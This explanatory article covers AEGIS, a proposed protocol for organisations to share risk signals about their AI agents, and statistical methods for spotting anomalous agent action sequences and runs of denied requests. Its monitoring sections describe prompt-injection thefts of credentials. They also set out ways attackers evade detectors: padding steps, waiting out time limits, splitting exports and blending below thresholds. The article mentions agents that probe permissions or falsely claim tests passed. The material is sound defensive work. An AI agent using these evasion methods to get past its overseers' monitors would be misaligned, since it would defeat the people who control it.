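# Shared risk signals among organisations that run AI agents: what they record and how subscribers use them

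## What a shared risk signal is and why organisations would exchange them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as querying a database or sending a message. An organisation can check those actions before they reach its systems by installing a governance runtime, which is software between the agent and outside systems. The runtime allows, denies or escalates each action the agent proposes, and logs the result. Escalating an action means holding it until a person has reviewed it. Over time the log becomes a history of what agents attempt, and parts of it would interest other organisations, particularly those whose agents run on the same models or use the same tools.

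A risk signal is a short, structured warning that someone has seen a risky pattern of agent behaviour. It includes a severity and a measure of the sender's confidence. The organisation that sends the signal is its publisher, and an organisation that receives it is a subscriber.

The most explicit design for this kind of exchange is AEGIS (Architectural Enforcement and Governance of Intelligent Systems), a set of specifications that a small project, the AEGIS Initiative, began self-publishing in March 2026. It is unrelated to Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework*, a research firm's guidance for corporate security teams. AEGIS covers both the runtime inside each organisation and a federation protocol, GFN-1, for messages between runtimes in different organisations.

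### One action through a governance runtime

The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS FAQ* (2026) gives the example of a company's security agent, agent:soc-01, that needs to find accounts with more than ten failed logins. If the company uses a runtime, the agent sends it a proposal instead of querying the login records directly. The proposal contains the agent's identity, the requested capability (telemetry.query), the resource (the authentication logs) and the search terms.

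In the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Reference Architecture* (2026), a gateway first checks that the proposal is well formed and verifies the agent's identity. A decision engine then looks up telemetry.query in a registry of capabilities, confirms that this agent may use it, scores the risk of the request in context and applies the company's policies. It returns one of four decisions, defined in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Complete Specification Suite & Index* (2026): allow, deny, escalate, or require confirmation, which means the user must expressly consent first. Here the decision is allow. The runtime records the agent's identifier, the capability, the decision and the time, and a separate component, the tool proxy, runs the search. A further log entry records the outcome.

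Other requests from the same agent would fare differently. One sample policy in the reference architecture escalates any attempt to deploy software to a production system. If nobody has entered a capability in the registry, the runtime denies the request, because the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0001* (2026) makes refusal the default. (RFC, for "request for comments", is engineers' usual name for a numbered specification.)

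RFC-0001 compares the runtime to a security guard who keeps a notebook. The notebook is the runtime's log, which is the part that matters for sharing. A database's own log contains only the queries that reached the database, while the runtime's log also contains the requests it denied. Other organisations would have no interest in one search for failed logins, but they might be interested in forty refused requests for customer records from an agent that had just read an unfamiliar web page. If an agent can reach the database by another route, the runtime has no record of what it did there.

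### Five kinds of message

The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0004* (2026) specifies what each of GFN-1's five message types must contain. Suppose one company sends all five over a summer.

| Message type | What it tells subscribers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | The publisher has changed one of its own rules | From Monday the company's runtime escalates every log search that covers customer accounts |
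| Circumvention report | A particular technique gets round a control, and certain measures counter it | An agent can split a large export into small queries that each stay below the review limit; cap the hourly total |
| Risk signal | The publisher has seen a risky pattern, and it is rising, stable or falling | Agents that read outside web pages are requesting log searches unrelated to their tasks; severity high, confidence 0.7, rising |
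| Governance attestation | A check of someone's governance over a stated period passed, failed or partly passed | The company's runtime passed a check of its April records |
| Incident notice | Something has happened to particular systems, and containment has reached a certain stage | An agent copied login records to an outside server on 3 June; the company has closed the route |

Policy updates and attestations describe how somebody governs agents, and need not involve a threat. In an example from the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0018* (2026), a member of the network certifies that, between 1 April and 1 May 2026, an agent complied with a profile based on the US government's AI risk framework. A subscriber might rely on that when deciding whom to work with, but would not learn from it what to watch for.

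The other three are warnings, and they differ in how much the publisher has to know before sending one. A circumvention report must describe the technique, list the capabilities it affects and recommend countermeasures, so the publisher must already understand the technique. An incident notice requires an event, with a detection time and a list of affected systems. A publisher can send a risk signal before it understands the technique or any harm has occurred. The risk signal is also the only one of the five for which RFC-0004 requires a confidence figure, between 0 and 1. The company in the table could have sent its risk signal weeks before it understood the split exports or lost any records. Because a risk signal requires less knowledge, it was also the message most likely to be a false alarm, and it gave subscribers a reason to look harder without telling them what to fix.

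The AEGIS documents do not keep strictly to these distinctions. The AEGIS Initiative's *Article VIII — Collective Defense*, part of the project's constitution, calls all five message types "signal categories". The sample warning in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Risk Scoring & Decision Thresholds* (2026) concerns prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions in material that an agent reads. The document labels the warning an incident, though it reports a vulnerability, and ties it to the capability telemetry.query, which is not among the required fields of a risk signal in RFC-0004. Anyone building the system would have to choose which version to follow.

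### The argument for collective defence

Article VIII gives companies a reason to tell others, including competitors, what their agents have done. Its argument is that an attacker who gets past one organisation's controls will try the same technique elsewhere. Without a warning from the first victim, each of the others must discover the technique alone, "at full cost, on their own timeline", as the AEGIS Initiative puts it. Article VIII presents this exchange as an extension of threat-intelligence sharing in cybersecurity, which it treats as an established way to speed up detection, response and recovery, though it gives no figures.

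Article VIII derives a weaker obligation from this than its language suggests. Every compliant runtime must be able to publish and receive signals, but each operator chooses which categories to send, which to accept and from whom. Signals are advisory, so no other member of the network can override a local decision. The article also calls withholding governance intelligence "a governance failure", which fits poorly with an operator's freedom to withhold it.

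Sharing warnings creates an incentive problem. A subscriber benefits from other organisations' warnings whether or not it sends any. A publisher spends staff time on a warning and may reveal something embarrassing about its own systems, while most of the benefit goes to others. If subscribers reply that they have seen the same pattern, the publisher learns that it is not the only one with the fault, but it is doubtful that this is enough to keep companies publishing. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Roadmap* (2026) rates reluctance to share data as a high-impact risk and proposes voluntary participation, privacy-preserving protocols and legal frameworks. Confidentiality is also central to the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026 for AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

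Article VIII's premise is that a technique that works in one deployment will be tried in every other. The argument does not need a premise this strong, but it requires four things to be true of a given warning.

Sharing a risk signal helps only if the pattern it records recurs at other organisations. Attackers have a motive to reuse what works. Two companies whose agents run on the same model and call the same tool server may also see the same misbehaviour with no attacker involved. Article VIII, which focuses on adversaries, does not discuss this case, but it strengthens the argument for sharing. However, many of a runtime's refusals will have purely local causes. RFC-0001 predicts friction from the default refusal until operators have tuned their registries. If an agent is refused forty times because somebody forgot to register a capability, other organisations have nothing to learn from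 it.

The warning also has to reach subscribers before the behaviour it describes does. The roadmap's target is to spread critical warnings in under an hour. That would be fast enough against a criminal group that works through its victims over several weeks, but it may be too slow against automated attacks. In the preprint *AEGIS*, Tannenbaum, the project's maintainer, reports that ungoverned agents in his laboratory found vulnerabilities and built offensive tools "at machine speed". Fast delivery also makes little difference if the publisher's staff take a fortnight to notice the pattern in their own log.

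The subscriber must then be able to recognise the pattern in its own records. This is hard because each organisation fills its own capability registry. One company may register a log search as telemetry.query while another registers it under a different name, so a warning in the first company's vocabulary would match nothing at the second. A shared catalogue of threats helps. AEGIS has one, ATX-1, which listed 58 techniques under ten tactics by April 2026, according to a project catalogue from the AEGIS Initiative (2026). But a subscriber cannot tell from a technique's label alone which entries in its log are instances of it.

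Finally, under the AEGIS scoring scheme, a warning changes the automatic outcome only when the risk score is already near a threshold. Otherwise, the protection depends on a person who reads the signal and changes a rule. One relevant warning from a trusted publisher adds 0.2 to a score that runs from 0 to 10, and all such warnings together can add at most 1. In the scheme's worked example, an agent asks to search a production security system at three in the morning. The score is 2.87 with one active warning and 2.67 without it, and in both cases the runtime allows the search under closer monitoring.

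A warning does good only if all four requirements are met, so their probabilities multiply. If each were met half the time, given that the earlier ones had been, one warning in sixteen would do any good. An exchange could still be worth running at that rate if the harm it averted was serious and subscribers could handle the other fifteen warnings with little effort. Article VIII does not discuss the effort of handling those fifteen.

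### How far AEGIS has got

In the spring of 2026, AEGIS's system for sharing between organisations was still only a design. RFC-0001 and RFC-0004 were both created on 5 March, and the project froze them as final on 26 March. RFC-0001 states that there were no AEGIS deployments when it was drafted. The roadmap, also dated 5 March, has five stages and places the project in the first, publication of the architecture. A working reference runtime was due in the second half of 2026. Work on the federation network, the final stage, was due to start in the third quarter of 2027 and finish in the second half of 2028. The goals for that stage are at least 20 participating organisations and a million events a month. The first pilot with more than one organisation was also still only planned.

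The project was largely one person's work. In *RFC-0016*, Tannenbaum (2026) waived the public comment period "per sole-maintainer authority" and promised ordinary review once there was a community of contributors. The network was at an early stage when he wrote his task list of 30 March. The federation website lacked the files that would let another organisation's software discover it, and the instructions for joining were still to be drafted. Ten days later, RFC-0018 recorded that the federation had a message format for attestations and a trust model, but no protocol that joined them into a working system. Even so, the project's catalogue listed 73 specification documents by 11 April, five of them about federation.

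Outside review did lead to one visible change. RFC-0004 credits Mattijs Moens, the founder of Sovereign Shield, with a review on 15 March that changed how a runtime treats its own agents. The earlier draft combined security evidence and an agent's track record in one trust score, so a long good record could soften the response to a detected threat. The project separated the two because of Moens's objection. This was a substantive correction, and more reviewers would probably find similar problems in other parts of the design.

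The FAQ, the roadmap and the April catalogue do not name any participating organisation. The FAQ lists only types of possible members, such as cloud providers, AI laboratories and government agencies. The project's documents also contain no results from an exchange of signals. The closest test is in Tannenbaum's preprint, which reproduced an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*, with seven autonomous agents. He reports that AEGIS, his own system, blocked every exploit he evaluated while the agents could still communicate. The test covered a runtime's ability to stop actions inside one laboratory and did not involve warning a second organisation.

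## Spotting unusual sequences of agent actions

A governance runtime checks one action at a time, so an attack made up entirely of permitted actions can get through. Suppose a company has an agent that installs outside software. The agent is allowed to read suppliers' web pages for installation guides, fetch access keys from the company's secret store because installers need them, and write to outside addresses because suppliers have to confirm licences. If a supplier's page contains hidden instructions, the agent could read the page, fetch a key and send it to an attacker, and the runtime would allow all three actions.

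In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) staged a longer version of this attack at Uber, copying one published by the security firm Zenity. A malicious email created a ticket in the issue tracker, with instructions hidden in its text. When a coding agent opened the ticket, it read local configuration files and sent the credentials in them to an outside server. ADR, the company's monitoring system, connected the steps and raised an alert. The final web request alone would have given little sign of an attack, because coding agents make web requests all day.

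The harm depends on the order of the actions as well as their combination. An agent that sends its message before fetching the key has leaked nothing. Order also matters when there is no attacker. *TrajAD* (2026) points out that an agent stuck in a loop can make calls that each look plausible, so a filter that examines each call in isolation will miss the loop.

The anomaly score in AEGIS does not take the preceding action into account. The runtime compares each proposed action with the same agent's actions over the previous 30 days, using the capability, the time of day, the day of the week, the size of the parameters and the target. An agent that normally makes ten calls a day and suddenly makes a thousand gets 0.95 out of 1. But if the installing agent read the page, fetched the key and sent it to the attacker during office hours, only the unfamiliar address might raise the score.

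### Scoring a sequence against a baseline

To detect the theft from the order of the agent's actions, the company needs a baseline of which actions normally follow which. The simplest version is a first-order Markov chain, which assumes that the probability of the next action depends only on the current one. The company estimates these probabilities by counting. If the agent has fetched a key 1,000 times and logged in to the test server immediately afterwards 300 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.3.

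The surprise of a transition is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a transition with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise and one with probability 1/4 has two. Adding the surprise of each transition in a sequence is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities.

| Transition | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an installation request, then reads the supplier's page | 0.5 | 1.00 |
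| Reads the page, then fetches a key | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Fetches the key, then logs in to the test server | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| Fetches the key, then writes to an outside address | 0.001 | 9.97 |

An ordinary installation ends with the login and scores 4.1 bits. The theft ends with the outside message instead and scores 12.3 bits, which makes it about 300 times less likely than the installation under the baseline.

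The estimate can be 0.001 even if the agent has never written to an outside address straight after fetching a key. A plain count would give that transition a probability of zero and infinite surprise. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent traces to estimate reliability, avoids this by adding one to every count. Say the agent has eight kinds of action and a run can end in success or failure, which makes ten possible next steps. If the log holds 990 key fetches and none was followed by an outside message, the estimate is 1 in 1,000. With only 40 fetches it would be 1 in 50, or 5.6 bits of surprise, so the same unprecedented step scores much lower in a short log than in a long one.

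The company must also decide how large a score should trigger an alarm. A limit on the total does not work, because totals grow with length. Tasks in a benchmark by Li and colleagues average 28.5 tool calls. At the ordinary installation's rate, a harmless session of 28 transitions would score 38 bits, three times the theft's score. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but dilutes a single strange step in a long session. *An Efficient Anomaly Detection Framework for Wireless Sensor Networks Using Markov Process* (2025), which deals with sensor readings, instead flags any single transition whose probability falls below a set limit. With a limit of 0.01, the company would catch the theft however long the session was.

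Even a well-chosen limit only identifies rare behaviour. *CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about drug interactions. During the baseline period it usually expressed uncertainty, cited a source or referred the user to a clinician, so the model gave cautious answers a probability of 0.96. A confident answer with no source had a probability of 0.04 and counted as a surprise. The answer might still have been correct, and *CENTRY* warns against treating surprise as proof of harm.

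### What the score misses

In the worked example, the last transition would score 9.97 bits even if the agent had never read the supplier's page or any other outside content, because a first-order chain predicts each action only from the one before it. This makes the chain easy to evade. The hidden instructions could tell the agent to write a note after fetching the key and only then send its message. If a note follows a key fetch with probability 0.3, and a message follows a note with the same probability, the whole theft scores 5.8 bits, which is hardly more per step than an ordinary installation.

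Looking at longer sequences of actions helps to some extent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tried to identify failing runs of coding agents from the last few transitions in each run. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On runs of SWE-agent, the last three transitions gave 0.746 and the last ten gave 0.825. On a second dataset, SWE-smith, the figures were only 0.546 and 0.590. Longer sequences also need far more data. Eight kinds of action make 64 possible pairs but more than a billion possible sequences of ten, and no company has a log long enough to show how often each one occurs.

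New tasks cause false alarms. *TRACE* (2026), an intrusion detector that learns from normal activity, raises them for legitimate changes that were absent from its reference data. If a company moves to a different secret store over a weekend, every installation on Monday will look unusual. Updating the reference data frequently would fix this, but it would also let an attacker who starts slowly get malicious activity accepted as normal.

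A careful attacker can also imitate ordinary work from the start. In a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect offensive agents to stay below anomaly thresholds and blend in with legitimate ones. They also expect attackers to increasingly spread the steps of an attack over several models and platforms, so that no single log contains the whole sequence. These are mostly forecasts, but if they come true, even a perfect baseline at one company would cover only part of an attack.

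AEGIS requires at least ten past actions for a baseline and gives an agent with none an anomaly score of 0.0, on the instruction to "assume normal". A query at two in the morning scores 0.7 if it comes from an established agent that usually works office hours, but zero if it comes from an agent registered an hour ago. The rule is practical because treating every new agent as abnormal would cause many escalations on its first day, and other parts of the AEGIS risk score still apply to new agents. But a zero doesn't distinguish a new agent from one with a long record of good behaviour. It would be better to record the score as missing, or to start the new agent on the baseline of older agents that do the same job.

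### Tests on agent traces

Several research groups have published results from detectors more capable than a first-order chain. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to AEGIS, comes closest to the situation of a governance runtime. It uses only the tool calls and responses that a gateway records, without the agent's instructions or reasoning. The system first works out the usual order of tools and cuts long traces into short, stable units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis flags a new trace if the order is unfamiliar or a condition does not hold.

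They tested it on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated procurement agent, and then on a real system that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. That system works in five fixed stages. The company's own testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which, among other effects, made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The attack contained no obviously malicious text, so a check on individual steps would probably have missed it.

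ADR relies more on what an agent's actions mean than on how rare they are. It collects the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls from employees' laptops. One language model screens each session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones, with access to the tools' source code, company policies and a list of known attacks. When Li and colleagues published, ADR had run at Uber for over ten months and covered more than 7,200 machines.

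Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, converted the text of each tool call and response into numbers, then trained classifiers on labelled sessions from a public dataset, RAS-Eval. The training and test data shared no tasks. When tasks did overlap, the AUROC of a detector without access to the text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could memorise which tools belonged to which task.

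The table gives the best TraceAegis result on the clinic agent and the result for Zavrak's best classifier, a collection of decision trees.

| Test | Data | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 300 abnormal traces and about 300 normal ones | 96% | About 3% of normal traces |
| Liu and colleagues, company system | 140 sequences that testers had altered | 94% | No figure |
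| Li and colleagues, benchmark | 42 malicious tasks and 260 ordinary ones | 67% | None |
| Li and colleagues, Uber | More than 10,000 sessions a day | Unknown | 49% of alerts |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 normal ones | 93% | 7% of normal sessions |

The two tests on working systems deserve the most weight, but each leaves out half of what a company would want to know. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences at the technology company, but there is no count of false alarms on ordinary sessions. False alarms can be frequent. On the clinic agent, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 36% of normal traces when it ran on a small language model, Gemma 3. A workflow with five fixed stages is also about the easiest kind to profile, and a general office assistant would have a much less regular baseline.

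At Uber, analysts judged 34% of ADR's alerts to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. Another 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly by the company's own security testers. The other 49% were false alarms, largely caused by complicated sessions such as analysing large codebases. Nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed at Uber. It raised no false alarms on its benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark's ordinary tasks were easier than real work.

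Benchmarks also contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a company is likely to meet. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts varied from 4% to 12%, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks.

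The same arithmetic applies to the better results in the table. In 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are attacks, a detector with the rates Zavrak measured would raise 185 correct alerts and about 700 false ones. A company with enough analysts might accept that for its own use, but it could not reasonably pass all 885 alerts to other organisations. Somebody has to sort them first, as Uber's analysts did.

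### From a local sequence to a shareable pattern

Once an analyst has confirmed that a sequence was a real attack, the publisher has to choose what to send. The score is the wrong choice because it measures how unusual the sequence was at the publisher's company, not at the subscriber's. At another company, the installing agent might routinely send new keys to suppliers, so that an outside message follows a key fetch one time in five. If the other steps were as common as before, the same theft would score 4.6 bits there instead of 12.3, about as much as a normal installation at the first company.

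Sending the trained detector would not solve the problem. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. None did better than chance (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52), although one design reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, but unfamiliar tool names do not fully explain the failure, because detectors that read the full text of each call also failed. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks and in how their creators generated the traces. Moving between them is therefore a harder test than moving between two similar companies, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a detector will work elsewhere.

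One detector in the study did transfer. AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. The question is general, and the local details come from the session under examination. A shared pattern could divide the work in a similar way, with a general description from the publisher and the local facts from the subscriber. (AlignmentCheck was no cure for false alarms. At a 2% attack rate, with an openly available model behind it, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would have been correct.)

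To describe the theft of the key, the publisher could give the class of tool used for each action, the order of the actions and the time span. The difficulty is choosing how general to make the description.

| Pattern the publisher could send | What it would match elsewhere |
|---|---|
| agent:install-04 calls vendor_docs.fetch, vault.read_key and mail.send_external within 94 seconds | Nothing, unless another company happens to use the same names |
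| An agent reads content from outside the organisation, then a stored credential, then sends data to an address it has not used before, all within ten minutes | Similar thefts, and some first dealings with a new supplier |
| An agent reads something and then sends something | Almost every agent that handles email |

There is some evidence that people can define patterns at the middle level. *TraceDance* (2026) drew on about 250,000 real sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, to define 28 families of undesirable behaviour. It included only recurring families that could be located from events in the trace. One is repeating a failed action without changing anything, and another is claiming that software tests have passed when the agent never ran them. Neither description mentions a particular company or tool, so another organisation could look for the same behaviour in its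 own logs.

Written patterns can also improve detection, at least within one company. ADR's list of known attacks includes short guidance, such as a reminder to watch for unauthorised access to repository secrets. When Li and colleagues removed the list, the detection rate on their benchmark fell from 67% to 59%. The same company wrote the guidance and the benchmark, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Another organisation's patterns would be likely to help less.

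A pattern that is too broad causes false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested behavioural rules for finding unauthorised agents on company computers, using 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. Two sets of rules each flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including an ordinary installation of software packages. The others were programs that behaved like agents and differed from them only in the remote service they contacted. A detector that also identified the service flagged none of the nine and still found every agent. The test was small, but it suggests that checking one well-chosen detail can prevent most false alarms. In the pattern for the stolen key, that detail is the unfamiliar address.

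Abstraction also discards information that detectors need. One of Zavrak's models reached an AUROC of 0.917 with the text of calls and responses, but only 0.64 with just the tool names, the length of each response and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly alter a tool's inputs and outputs, not the choice of tools, so an abstract pattern contained little evidence of them. Such a pattern should work better on a theft that adds an unusual step. But if an attacker only swaps one file path for another, the classes and order of the tools stay the same, and no pattern of this kind will reveal the attack.

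The publisher can recover some of the loss by describing how the steps connect. Zavrak's system links two calls when text from the first response reappears in the second call's arguments. A pattern could likewise require that part of the credential appear in the outgoing message. The subscriber can check this in its own log without the publisher revealing the credential or the message. In Zavrak's tests, such links added little once the detector had the full text, so their value in a pattern without the text has yet to be shown. They would also fail if the agent encoded the credential before sending it.

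It also helps to send only the steps that matter. When Liu and colleagues stopped TraceAegis from splitting traces into short units, the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 97% to 65%. The pattern should allow other actions between its steps, or an attacker could evade it by having the agent write a note between two of them. The time limit is harder to set, because an attacker who knows it is ten minutes can tell the agent to wait eleven, but a limit of a week would match many unrelated events.

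Before sharing a pattern, the publisher can test it on its own past logs. If it matches forty of last month's ordinary sessions, it is too broad. Even if it matches few, it may still be too broad for other organisations. For example, a company whose agents regularly deliver keys to new suppliers would see matches every day.

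## Reading repeated denials

The attacks in the previous section consisted of actions that the runtime allowed. A run of denials may be the first sign of an attack that is failing, but it often has a more ordinary cause. Suppose the installing agent, which normally has 85% of its requests approved, receives six denials in ten minutes. An analyst has to find out why before the company changes a rule or warns anyone else.

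### What causes a run of denials

| Cause | What happens | Detail in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permission | The agent's job requires a capability that nobody granted it | Same capability and same reason in every session since the agent started, while other requests succeed |
| Retry loop | The agent repeats a refused request without changing it | Identical target and parameters, seconds apart, in one session |
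| New policy | A rule now forbids what the agent did last week | The policy version changed just before the first denial, and other agents have the same problem |
| Injected instructions | The agent follows commands hidden in something it read | The agent read outside content first, and the requests have nothing to do with its task |
| Testing a limit | The agent, or its user, tries to find out what the runtime will allow | Requests with a similar aim that change after each denial, sometimes over several sessions |

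A new policy is the easiest of these to confirm. Under the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Message Schemas & Field Specifications* (2026), every decision includes a reason and the policy set version. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Constitution* also makes changes to the capability registry subject to audit, so an analyst can compare the time of a change with that of the first denial. If the same rule blocks thirty agents within minutes of an update, analysts don't need to investigate each agent separately.

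It is harder to tell injected instructions from a user who is testing a limit. If the installing agent reads a supplier's page and then requests payroll records, the page is a likely source of the request, but the user may have asked for the records. An AEGIS proposal has no field for the user's original request, so the analyst has to find the conversation through the session identifier. The schema requires only three of six context fields, and a valid proposal can omit that identifier. Another of the six is the reason for the request, but the agent's side supplies it, so an agent under an attacker's control could enter "incident_response". A company that wants to investigate denials should make the session identifier compulsory and give the stated reason little weight.

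The runtime itself can also cause repeated denials. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Protocol Overview & Design Principles* (2026) specifies that a time-out leads to a denial, so an overloaded runtime may refuse harmless requests from every agent at once.

### An alarm on the approval rate

*AEGIS ATM-1 Mitigations & Defense Strategies* (AEGIS Initiative, 2026) describes DC-4, a control for unusual patterns of decisions. It compares the share of an agent's requests that the runtime approves with that agent's past average. The sample settings are an average of 0.85, a standard deviation of 0.05 and an alert at three standard deviations, so the lower limit is 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.70. With these settings, DC-4 raises an alert if the runtime approves 13 of the installing agent's 20 requests (0.65), but not if it approves 15 (0.75).

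The upper limit in the sample settings is 1.00, which no approval rate can exceed, so these settings would miss a rise in approvals. Yet the example alert for DC-4 is for a rise from 90% to 98%, which the document scores as 4.0 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the score would be only 1.6, and a score of 4.0 would require a standard deviation of 0.02. A rise deserves attention because an agent that has learnt to get round a policy will receive fewer denials, and the document lists evasion among the attacks DC-4 should detect.

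DC-4 also doesn't specify how many requests the rate should cover. If the company calculates it over ten requests, an agent whose behaviour has not changed will fall below 0.70 about one time in twenty by chance. An agent that makes 100 requests a day would then cause a false alarm roughly every two days. The document's sample response to an anomaly alert is to revoke the agent's credentials for 24 hours. A long window can miss a real problem, because twenty denials in a row after 180 ordinary requests lower the rate only to 0.765, which is still above the threshold.

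### A test that updates after every request

A sequential test reconsiders the evidence after each request, so there is no need to choose a window. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied this method, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, to port scans, in which an outsider tries many addresses on a network to find computers that respond. Scanners do not know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail, while ordinary visitors mostly succeed. An agent probing a company's permissions is in a similar position to a scanner.

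To adapt the test, suppose the runtime denies 15% of requests in normal work and 60% of requests from an agent that is probing. A denial is then 0.60/0.15 = 4 times as likely under probing as in normal work, and an approval is 0.40/0.85 = 0.47 times as likely. The company starts with odds of 1, treating the two explanations as equally likely, and multiplies by 4 for each denial and by 0.47 for each approval.

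The alert threshold depends on the error rates the company will accept. Jung and colleagues divide the desired detection rate by the tolerable false-alarm rate, so a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate give a threshold of 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three straight denials raise the odds to 64, too low for an alert, and a fourth raises them to 256. Four denials and one approval would give odds of about 120, still enough for an alert, but a second approval would lower them to 57.

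Jung and colleagues assumed success rates of 80% for ordinary visitors and 20% for scanners, so each failure also multiplies the odds that a visitor is a scanner by four. They tested the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. It caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had flagged, after an average of 4.0 attempts at one site and 4.3 at the other. The existing system flagged visitors only after they had tried 20 addresses. At the larger site, the method wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless visitors. This figure is less reliable than the detection result because the researchers partly used failure rates to decide who was harmless, which they acknowledge is nearly circular.

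Of the 33 false alarms, 29 were web crawlers and proxies, which make many failed connections during legitimate work. Some agents will also trigger false alarms this way. For example, a security agent that tests access controls should receive denials all day, so the company would need a separate normal rate for it.

If one session in a thousand involves probing, the odds of 256 from four straight denials raise the probability of probing to about 20%. The test also compares only two explanations, probing and normal activity. A missing permission can make the runtime refuse nearly everything an agent requests, and the test would then favour probing. An alert should therefore prompt an analyst to check the log, and should not revoke anything automatically.

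Two changes are necessary for agents that run for months. Jung and colleagues stop testing a visitor once the odds fall to a lower threshold, about 0.01 here, which an agent would reach after seven straight approvals. If it read a malicious page the next day, the test would no longer be running. The company should restart the test in each session and whenever an agent reaches the lower threshold. It should also keep an alarm on the approval rate, because an agent that makes two permitted requests for every refused one will lower its odds over time. DC-4 would catch its approval rate of 0.67 over a long enough period.

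### Counting distinct requests

Jung and colleagues note that multiplying the odds is valid only if each outcome is independent of the earlier ones, both for agents that are probing and for agents that are not. A retry loop breaks this assumption. AEGIS requires identical requests under identical policies to receive identical decisions, so once the runtime has refused a request, an exact repeat is bound to fail whether or not the agent is probing. The repeat therefore provides no evidence and should multiply the odds by 1. If the installing agent sends the same refused request four times, the odds should be multiplied by 4 in total, but counting every denial would multiply them by 256 and raise an alert.

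To detect port scans, Jung and colleagues counted only the first attempt to reach each address, so that retries did not inflate the count. A company could likewise count each distinct request once per session, but it would have to decide which requests are distinct. If it compares every parameter, a loop that adds the current time to each request will register as a new request every time. If it compares only the capability and the target, an agent that asks one database for a hundred customers' records will register as making a single request. It would be sensible to ignore parameters that change by themselves, such as times and message numbers, and compare those that identify the data.

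Distinct requests can be denied for the same reason. If nobody gave the installing agent access to a folder, that one mistake can produce eight denials when the agent requests eight files there. Grouping the denials by the rule behind them would make this obvious to an analyst. A policy change can also make the previous normal denial rate out of date. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) addresses the equivalent problem in networks where computers and services come and go.

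### Denials in the AEGIS risk score

The largest component of the AEGIS risk score, with a weight of 0.30, is an agent's history over the past 24 hours, but this component does not count denials. According to the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Risk Scoring & Decision Thresholds* (2026), the runtime calculates a failure rate by dividing the number of execution reports with the status "failed" by the number of all execution reports. A denied action is not executed, and the message schema does not require a report for it. An agent with forty denials and ten successful actions would therefore have a failure rate of zero.

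Sometimes the runtime allows an action but the tool then refuses it. The schema gives this the status "permission_denied", which is separate from "failed". Read literally, the formula counts these refusals in the total but not as failures, so they make the agent look more reliable.

Leaving denials out of the failure count can change a decision. In the scheme's example of a search at three in the morning, two failures in fifty attempts account for 0.12 of a score of 2.87. If the agent instead had forty denials and ten successes, and the formula counted the denials as failures, its history would contribute 2.4 and raise the score to 5.15, just above the level at which the runtime escalates a request to a person.

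Simply adding denials to the formula would be a mistake, however, because an agent with one missing permission could then have much of its legitimate work held for review. A separate alarm based on distinct requests would be safer. Analysts also shouldn't search for denials by risk score, because the runtime calculates the score only after its policies have allowed an action. In the schema's example of an unauthorised deployment, the refused request has a risk score of 0.0.

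### Denial limits in current products

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have limits on repeated denials. Each has a mode in which a second AI model reviews certain actions instead of the user. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
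| Total denials | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews within a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user to approve actions again | Ends the agent's turn |

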